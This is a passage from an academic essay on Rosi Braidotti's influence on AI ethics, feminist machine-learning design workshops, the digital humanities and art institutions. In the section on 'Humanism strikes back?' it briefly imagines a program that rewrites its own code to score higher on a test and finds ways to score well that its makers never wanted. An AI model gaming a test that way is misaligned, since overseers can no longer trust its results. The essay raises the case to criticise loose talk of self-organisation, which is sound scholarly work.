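The paper cites Braidotti with approval but doesn't depend on her. It cites her in its background theory, alongside Hayles and Haraway, for the idea that relations form the subject. It cites Barad, Haraway and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane for the principle that moral consideration comes from relationships. The principle that consideration should match what a system can do in a relationship comes from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. The paper cites Braidotti again for its ecological principle,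 which holds that nobody should extend moral standing to AI while ignoring the energy, water and minerals it consumes. That principle would stand without her, because the paper also supports it with Kate Crawford's work on AI supply chains and several measurements of carbon emissions.

The paper would have been better if it had relied more on Braidotti. Its tiers measure how deep a relationship goes, whereas her affirmative ethics is concerned with what the relationship enables people to do. In a survey the paper cites, 1,006 student users of Replika were lonelier than typical populations, yet 3% said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. Suppose one companion encourages a lonely user to ring her sister, and another acts hurt whenever she goes out. Both belong in tier 3, but Braidotti's test would distinguish them.

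The framework also has trouble establishing what it sets out to. Its duties of transparency and design accountability protect users, and even in tier 3, the stated reason for moral consideration is the imbalance of power between a person and a system designed to attract her. If a company deletes a companion overnight, that imbalance explains why the company has wronged a grieving user, but gives no reason to think that anyone has wronged the software.

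Dubravka Cecez-Kecmanovic, a scholar of information systems, is less interested in the standing of machines than in the people affected by their decisions. In *Ethics in the world of automated algorithmic decision-making* (2025), she argues that automated systems cannot make ethical decisions in complex social matters. She sees an ethical decision as a response to a particular person, and she argues that an automated system cannot meet the demands that person makes on it, even with better data. Supporters of these systems see a decision as a detached calculation, so they expect a better calculator to be fairer.

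Cecez-Kecmanovic builds her ethics from Barad, who holds that things come into being through their relations, and from the relational ethics of Jarrett Zigon. Braidotti is not one of these two foundations, although she makes the same complaint about humanism. Their practical conclusions differ, since Braidotti wants marginalised groups to take over algorithms and Cecez-Kecmanovic considers it dangerous to automate decisions about people at all. Cecez-Kecmanovic's argument is strongest when a system refuses someone parole or a disability payment and the person has something to say that the form has no field for. It is weaker when a system grants something. A tax office that pays a widow a benefit automatically, without making her apply, responds to her less than an official with five minutes per file would, but it may treat her better.

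### From concepts to design exercises

The best case for a practical influence is the work of Goda Klumbytė, a researcher at the University of Kassel who has edited a book with Braidotti. Klumbytė, Claude Draude and Alex Taylor presented a study of a series of 2021 design workshops at FAccT 2022, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) explain in *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* that the organisers introduced one concept each day, which participants then used in exercises while designing an imaginary machine-learning system.

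"Situated knowledge" is Haraway's term for the idea that all knowledge comes from a particular position. The workshop version also draws on the Black feminist Patricia Hill Collins. Participants examined their own positions and asked which communities they felt accountable to. A team designing the triage system might notice that its members feel accountable to the hospital paying for the work but have never met a patient.

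With figuration, which the researchers take from Braidotti and Haraway, designers look for the figures hidden in a technology and the power relations that come with them. The triage data might contain the figure of a "good patient" who arrives promptly and describes her pain in the hospital's language. Once the designers have named this figure, they can ask which patients don't fit it.

In physics, diffraction is the pattern that waves make when they overlap or meet an obstacle. Barad uses the word for reading one body of thought through another. The workshops turned diffraction into a mapping exercise. A team of human-computer interaction practitioners marked what a system constructs, disrupts or interferes with, considering its technical parts, its operating logic, and the institutions and values around it. *Explaining the ghosts* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) includes a map of PredPol,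 software that predicts where crimes will happen.

Critical fabulation comes from the historian Saidiya Hartman, who uses it to write about enslaved people whose voices the archives exclude. Participants wrote stories about their system from several perspectives, especially ones that were missing. For the triage system, one story could follow the cleaner who tells the nurse that her pain is a three.

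Klumbytė and colleagues report that the exercises moved discussions from fairness towards justice. Participants also concluded that designers can hold a system to account only if they include themselves in its history and effects. The systems were imaginary, so the workshops could not show whether a model designed this way would make fewer or different mistakes. A useful next experiment would be to give two teams the same brief and data, have only one team do the exercises first, and compare the models they build.

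Figuration is the only one of the four concepts that comes partly from Braidotti, but the researchers also use her account of how to move a concept between fields. They reject the word "translation" in favour of her term "transposition", borrowed from music, where a melody changes key and remains recognisable. Translating "situated knowledge" into a data field for the annotator's postcode would lose most of the idea, whereas transposing it means inventing an exercise that keeps its criticism of power.

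*Explaining the ghosts* turns cartography, Braidotti's term for an account of one's own power, into a method. Engineers in explainable AI usually try to show why a model produced a particular output. Klumbytė and colleagues want explanations to cover the people who label the data and maintain the system, often for low pay. They follow the example of *Anatomy of an AI System*, in which Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler mapped the labour and natural resources behind a smart speaker. Braidotti is one of several sources for the method. Klumbytė and colleagues leave open whether designers could put it into practice or should treat it as guidelines.

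By the three-part test, this research builds on Braidotti's concepts and has changed how some people design, at least during workshops lasting a few days, but it has yet to change a system in use. Her influence is also easy to miscount. *Prospects for a New Materialist Informatics* (2022), Klumbytė and Draude's introduction to a journal issue on computing and matter, traces the field to Haraway, Hayles and cyberfeminism. Near the end, it uses Braidotti's usual formula, placing new technologies between the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Sixth Extinction, but does not mention her there.

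Klumbytė's book, *Feminist Machine Learning*, deals more directly with the mathematics, examining linear regression, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours. A German bookseller announced it for the end of November 2026, while an American listing gives 22 December. K-nearest neighbours classifies a new case by looking at the most similar old ones, and Klumbytė connects it to homophily, the tendency of like to associate with like. The connection matters because someone has to choose what counts as similar. Two patients may be similar in age and blood pressure but have very different incomes. The later chapters propose new design strategies and experimental algorithms, which would bring the concepts closer to working code than the workshops did.

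### Two objections from posthumanists

Jelle van Dijk, a design researcher at the University of Twente, welcomes posthumanism in design but thinks AI brings back the old humanism. In *Post-human interaction design, yes, but cautiously* (2020), he imagines a small household robot with a camera and a neural network that outputs 1 for a person and 2 for a cat. A posthumanist designer may want to study the home from the robot's perspective as well as the cat's. But engineers chose the categories "person" and "cat" and trained the network to reproduce them, so the robot's perspective is really the engineers' own.

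Van Dijk also finds the robot vacuum cleaner Cartesian, after René Descartes's separation of mind and body. A sensor measures the world outside, software represents it and reaches a judgment, and then the body moves. He argues that living creatures sense and act in a single process that keeps them alive. In his view, people who treat the vacuum cleaner as a companion are therefore projecting a humanist idea of the thinking agent onto it. He would rather see it as an extension of the data scientists who use it to observe the household, like a spy camera disguised as a pen.

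He sides with Braidotti in this dispute. He quotes her description of an embodied, collective form of accountability, which he found in an article by the design scholar Laura Forlano, and he wants engineers to rebuild AI so that it supports the community building she advocates. His statement of what AI should be for depends on her, but his criticism rests on theories of embodied cognition and would stand without her. He also leaves out her extension of intelligence to machines, the part of her work that fits his argument least.

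The cat example is dated because large language models learn mainly by predicting text, and their engineers don't choose the internal categories in advance. Companies still choose the data and the training goals, so human purposes shape the result. But it is harder to say that everything the system does was already somebody's judgment.

*Humanism strikes back?* (2025) argues that posthumanists have welcomed AI too quickly because it seems to unsettle humanist ideas. Posthumanists see agency in many kinds of matter, but the article holds that technical development without human supervision is different. It calls this "technical self-development" and distinguishes it from "post-dualist self-development". Theorists who treat the two as the same may promote technology that strengthens humanism and human supremacy.

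This is a good objection to Braidotti, who describes both living matter and technological networks as self-organising. A yeast culture grows by keeping itself alive. A program that rewrites its own code to score higher on a test may also develop without supervision, but somebody set the test, perhaps to sell more advertising. Calling both "self-organising" hides that person's role and the possibility that the program will find a way to score well that they never wanted.

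Van Dijk warns against seeing too much independence in machines, while *Humanism strikes back?* argues that posthumanists should study the kind of independence that machines do have. Van Dijk's warning is enough for a vacuum cleaner, but when a system changes after its release, someone also has to find out how it has changed.

### Who answers when agency is shared?

Suppose an AI triage system misses a heart attack. The vendor trained it, the hospital bought it, a manager made it slow to override, a nurse accepted its score, and an automatic update had changed the model the week before. All of them contributed to the result, including the software. Posthumanists are good at identifying these contributors, and an investigator who follows their approach will look beyond the nurse. But if all the contributors are accountable in some relational sense, each person or organization can blame the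 others.

Klumbytė and colleagues use "response-ability", a term taken from Haraway and Barad, to mean the capacity to respond to a system, and they deliberately make it broader than legal blame. The concept is useful before an accident because it gives a hospital, for example, a reason to make overrides quick and to teach nurses when to distrust a system's score. If an accident harms a patient, the family still needs rules of legal liability to know whom to sue.

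The law already separates causing harm from being liable for it. In many countries, the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for what it does, even if he was careful. The animal itself is not liable, although nobody considers it a mere tool. Legislators could likewise make a company liable for an AI system that it allows to develop unsupervised, because the company chose to allow this.

Braidotti's cartography could help to divide responsibility. The vendor can retrain the model and the manager can change the override rule, but the nurse may have had only ninety seconds to act, with a full waiting room. On this account, most of the responsibility lies with the vendor and the hospital. A court could reach the same result without deciding whether the software is a subject.

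## How did her students, collaborators and institutions spread her ideas to the digital humanities and art?

### A base in Utrecht

Utrecht University made Braidotti its founding professor of women's studies in 1988. According to her website, she later directed the Netherlands Research School of Women's Studies from 1995 to 2005 and the university's Centre for the Humanities from 2006 to 2016. The site also lists her as founding director of two European networks: NOISE, known for its summer school in gender studies, and ATHENA, which linked women's studies programmes across the continent. Through these networks, students elsewhere in Europe could encounter her ideas without enrolling at Utrecht.

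The research school still exists, now as the Netherlands Research School of Gender Studies. Kathrin Thiele directs it from Utrecht, according to her Utrecht University *Research Profile*. Braidotti retired in June 2022 but still teaches a summer school at the university every year, according to her own update on life since then.

Art was part of this teaching early on. In *Transposing NOISE and Voice*, Buikema and Lykke (2015) describe a Utrecht course from around 1990 called "Eros and Pathos", in which students read artworks as philosophy, including Judy Chicago's *The Dinner Party*, an installation with place settings for 39 women from history. Among them is Anna Maria van Schurman, who became Utrecht's first female student in 1636 and had to sit behind a curtain so she would not disturb the men. At the NOISE summer school, students finished one or two weeks of theory by performing what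 they had learned.

"Utrecht posthuman network" is a convenient name for the people who passed through these programmes and kept working together. The network is informal and has no official membership or budget.

### Who counts as her student?

Dissertation records list three doctorates that Braidotti supervised. *Third Wave Materialism* (Van der Tuin, 2008), on feminist theories of knowledge, argued that newer materialist work rearranges the categories that the philosopher Sandra Harding introduced. *Journalism of Relation* (Blaagaard, 2009), which Rosemarie Buikema co-supervised, examined whiteness in Danish journalism. Joeri Visser's 2019 thesis is about the late writings of the French dramatist Antonin Artaud. In a later blog post, *Life matters in Antonin Artaud's writings*, Visser (2021) still finds those texts "vibrating and full of potency", a phrase close to Braidotti's own vocabulary.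 By then he was running the French department of a secondary school near Rotterdam.

The total is probably higher than three. The list of activities on Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. Rosi Braidotti* page includes her primary supervision of the Artaud thesis but omits the other two, so it may omit more. It lists her only as an examiner for Nike Romano, who wrote about teaching the history of art and design at a South African university of technology, and Saskia Kroonenberg, who wrote about reading Antonio Gramsci today. Examiners judge finished theses, so Romano and Kroonenberg may have learned little from her in person.

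None of the three supervised theses is about technology. Blaagaard's comes closest, with a section on the "embodied netizen", a person who takes part in online life from a particular body and place. According to Utrecht University, Van der Tuin later worked on *Ethics of Coding*, a 2017 report on the "algorithmic condition" from a European research project that Felicity Colman chaired. Because this was nine years after Van der Tuin's doctorate and under Colman's leadership, Braidotti's supervision can explain only part of her turn to technology.

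The two continued to work together. They founded a book series on new materialism, the movement in philosophy and feminist theory that treats matter as active, and PhilPeople lists a 2024 volume they edited with Colman. Van der Tuin treats Braidotti as one of several sources of the movement. *New Materialism* (Dolphijn and van der Tuin, 2013) includes interviews with Braidotti, Karen Barad, Manuel DeLanda and Quentin Meillassoux.

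Goda Klumbytė, who has applied posthumanism to machine learning, and Emily Jones, who has applied it to the law of weapons, have co-edited books with Braidotti. These books have done more to connect her name with technology than the three dissertations have.

### Glossaries and a shared vocabulary

Braidotti edited the *Posthuman Glossary* (2018) with Maria Hlavajova, who directed the Utrecht art institution BAK. Braidotti then edited *More Posthuman Glossary* (2022) with Jones and Klumbytė. Each volume collects short entries by many authors on the field's terms. Klumbytė wrote for the first glossary and co-edited the second, so the books also brought younger researchers into the work.

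A glossary can establish a vocabulary because students can look up a term, learn who uses it and put it in their essays. For example, Nina Lykke, a gender scholar with ties to Linköping University in Sweden, wrote a four-page entry on "postdisciplinarity" for the 2018 glossary. A year later, in *Transversal Posthumanities*, Braidotti cited that entry when she argued that the new fields should loosen the hold of separate disciplines on knowledge.

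This is useful, but it makes influence harder to measure. A citation of Lykke looks like independent support, although Braidotti edited the book in which Lykke's piece appeared. If twenty contributors use "postdisciplinarity" in their own articles, a search will find twenty more uses of the word, but that doesn't show that anyone has changed how they do research.

*Posthuman Convergences* (2025) has a more practical aim. Klumbytė, Jones and Braidotti gathered researchers from marine biology, computer science, law and nursing, as well as the humanities, to write about methods. According to the publisher's description, people had so far applied posthumanism mostly within the humanities. Going by the page numbers on Utrecht University's *Personal profile* of her, Braidotti co-wrote about 60 of the book's roughly 380 pages, including the introduction, the conclusion and a chapter on the law of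 outer space, which extends her interest in who gets to settle other planets. Some of the other contributors may have used the same methods without her, so her influence on them has to be judged chapter by chapter.

### A programme for the digital humanities

Scholars in the digital humanities use computers to study texts, images and archives, and some also study digital culture itself. Braidotti calls this field and the environmental humanities the two pillars of the critical posthumanities. She traces the digital humanities to sources as different as linguistics, robotics, brain research and librarianship. She writes that most of the field's applications are resources such as digitised archives and concordances, which list every use of a word in a text. By 2019 the field had at least six specialist journals and an international network of centres.

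Braidotti wants the digital humanities to offer more than better search tools. She describes the field's subject of knowledge, meaning whoever does the knowing, as "AI-mediated". For example, a historian who searches a million newspaper pages reads only what the software retrieves, so the software helps determine what she can find out. Braidotti wants scholars to study that influence as part of their research. She also wants to open the field to artists, activists and ordinary citizens, whose projects belong to what she calls minor science.

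Braidotti and Fuller (2019) develop the technological side of her ideas in *The Posthumanities in an Era of Unexpected Consequences*, their introduction to a special issue of *Theory, Culture & Society*. Matthew Fuller works on media and software at Goldsmiths in London, and is not the sociologist Steve Fuller, who defends transhumanism. Braidotti and Matthew Fuller want humanities scholars to learn enough science to think along with it, sometimes as technologists themselves, and ask whether there could be a "citizen humanities" to match citizen science.

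Their main concept is transversality, which they take from Félix Guattari. In geometry, a transversal is a line that crosses other lines. Guattari used the idea in a psychiatric hospital, where a rota gave staff tasks normally done by another rank, so a doctor might wash dishes. The aim was to change how people related to each other and, as a result, what they could notice. A digital archive could try something similar by having its programmers spend a week answering readers' questions while the librarians label training data.

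Transversality also describes how an action in one area produces effects in another. Braidotti and Fuller's best example comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Each unit of work needed less coal and so cost less, and factories grew until they burned more in total. Braidotti and Fuller see the same pattern in email, which became so easy to send that it used up people's attention, until software began to sort and answer the messages. The reasoning also applies to AI. If a company halves the electricity its model uses per answer and people then ask three times as many questions, total consumption rises by half.

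Braidotti and Fuller call machine learning a "totemic indicator of posthumanity" for two reasons. First, its designers began with a simplified picture of the nervous system, and the resulting systems make their own abstractions, which can produce something new and push human workers out of the centre of the economy. Second, machine learning is generic. Its makers leave a system partly unfinished because it has to handle cases that its training didn't include, and Braidotti and Fuller describe this as an attempt to build a technology without preconceptions about its purpose. Their description dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and it fits today's general-purpose models better than it fit most systems of that time.

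In the same passage, Braidotti and Fuller consider the idea that such a system might seem innocent because it starts with no purpose of its own, but they immediately point to research showing that these systems can learn and repeat racist patterns. They are less careful with the word "unexpected". They admit that they may be "a little too benevolent" when they speak of chance, because some apparent accidents follow from choices and existing structures, but this admission should have changed their argument more than it does. If a company releases a model after its testers report a fault, the resulting harm may surprise the public, but the company expected it, so a scholar who maps unexpected consequences needs to record who expected them.

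A hypothetical example shows what the programme could add. A city scans 40,000 pages of old newspapers. The software reads the main Dutch daily almost perfectly but garbles a small paper that Surinamese migrants printed on a poor press. An ordinary quality check would catch the difference in accuracy. Braidotti and Fuller's approach would lead a researcher to examine how the scans change historians' work as well. Because searching is now so easy, historians stop visiting the reading room, where they used to find the migrants' paper on the shelf next to the daily. Their searches miss the garbled text, so the paper drops out of the histories they write. Fewer people read it than before, even though it is now available to everyone. Braidotti would also want the migrants' families to help choose what the city scans and to correct the text.

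Librarians could reach most of these conclusions from experience, and the programme leaves them to decide which effects to follow and when to stop.

### Citizen journalism as a test of uptake

Braidotti names citizen science and citizen journalism as examples of a different approach to the digital humanities. For citizen journalism, she cites a 2018 book by Bolette Blaagaard, who had written her doctorate under Braidotti and edited *The Subject of Rosi Braidotti* (2015), a collection about Braidotti's work, with van der Tuin. Such mutual support between a former student and her supervisor is normal in academia, but it is weak evidence that Braidotti's programme has reached people outside her circle.

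Blaagaard's dissertation is a fairer test of whether Braidotti's concepts are useful to another author. Blaagaard argues that Danish journalists' ideal of objectivity hides that they too write from a particular position, usually a white one. She wants them to see journalism as a relation between themselves and the people they report on. Her cases include Danish coverage of the former colonies in the Caribbean, a sperm bank that markets itself with the image of the Viking, and the 2005 controversy over cartoons of Muhammad.

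The criticism of objectivity in Blaagaard's thesis would hold without Braidotti, because it also draws on African-American critics of white feminism and European work on race. Her positive proposal depends more on Braidotti. It requires a journalist whose identity can change through encounters with others, and Blaagaard takes much of that idea from Braidotti's nomadic ethics, though she also draws on Simone de Beauvoir and the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant. The thesis is about reporters and their public, and computing has only a small part in it.

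### Art institutions

In September 2001, twelve years before the publication of *The Posthuman*, the book that made her widely known, Braidotti gave a talk at Tate Modern in London on the ethics of bios and zoe. Utrecht University also lists lectures at the Museum of Contemporary Art in Barcelona and the Haus der Kulturen der Welt in Berlin, and an advisory role with the Dutch art organisation If I Can't Dance, I Don't Want to Be Part of Your Revolution.

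Her closest tie is with BAK (*basis voor actuele kunst*, "base for contemporary art") in Utrecht. In 2007 she lectured on flexible citizenship in connection with *Citizens and Subjects*, the Dutch project at that year's Venice Biennale, and the university's record lists her as an organiser of the Dutch pavilion. She later became a BAK fellow, and in 2018 she and Hlavajova published their glossary. In its profile of her, BAK thanks her for introducing its staff to Michel Foucault's notion of "non-fascist life". BAK later ran a long programme called *Propositions for Non-Fascist Living*.

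This is the clearest case of her affecting an art institution, because BAK credits her and the idea appears in the title of a programme. The idea came from Foucault, who used it in a preface to a book by Deleuze and Guattari, but Braidotti brought it to people who could build exhibitions and debates around it. Counting references to *The Posthuman* would not measure this influence.

Braidotti's influence on the 2022 Venice Biennale is harder to judge. Its curator, Cecilia Alemani, wrote that many contemporary artists imagine a posthuman condition that challenges the supposedly universal ideal of the white, male "Man of Reason". Braidotti has made this criticism for decades, but the phrase comes from a 1984 book by the philosopher Genevieve Lloyd, who taught her in Australia, and other feminists also use it. Braidotti gave a keynote on posthuman feminism at the Biennale on 7 June 2022. The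 exhibition had opened in April, so her lecture could not have affected which works Alemani chose, though it could have affected how visitors understood them.

Braidotti is also a consultant to the Nieuwe Instituut, a museum of architecture, design and digital culture in Rotterdam. By her own account, she designs programmes there, lectures and hosts an intensive course every year. This gives her regular contact with people who commission and make digital work, though they may not use her ideas.

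### From influence on artists to changes in their art

Buikema and Lykke claim that feminist philosophy, and Braidotti's most of all, explicitly inspired Pussy Riot, the Russian punk group whose members went to prison after a protest in a Moscow cathedral. Braidotti gave a performance lecture in Oslo in 2014 in honour of two of the group's members. But Buikema and Lykke, who are her colleagues and were writing in a book about her, don't identify a song or an action that the group planned differently because of her. They quote the line "Mother of God, become a feminist", a demand that feminists could make without any theory of the nomadic subject.

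Braidotti sometimes takes ideas from artists rather than influencing them. She and Fuller discuss *FLUIDØ* (2017), a science fiction film by the artist Shu Lea Cheang, in which HIV has mutated into a drug that gives pleasure. The authorities control the virus more strictly now that people enjoy it than they did when it was killing outcasts. Defective androids and addicts become allies, and rows of men are milked for the drug like cows. Braidotti and Fuller use the film to explain how a long chain of consequences can reverse who has power over whom.

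To show that Braidotti's concepts had changed an artwork involving AI, a critic would need evidence from the making of the work. A quotation from *The Posthuman* on the wall beside it would show only that the artist had read the book. Suppose an artist trains an image generator on the portraits in a city museum and hangs the new faces in frames. Then she reads Braidotti on cartography and adds the names of the workers who labelled the scans, a note of who paid for the commission, and an empty frame for every servant the museum's painters had not considered worth a portrait. If her notebooks show that she added the empty frames after the reading, the concept changed the work.
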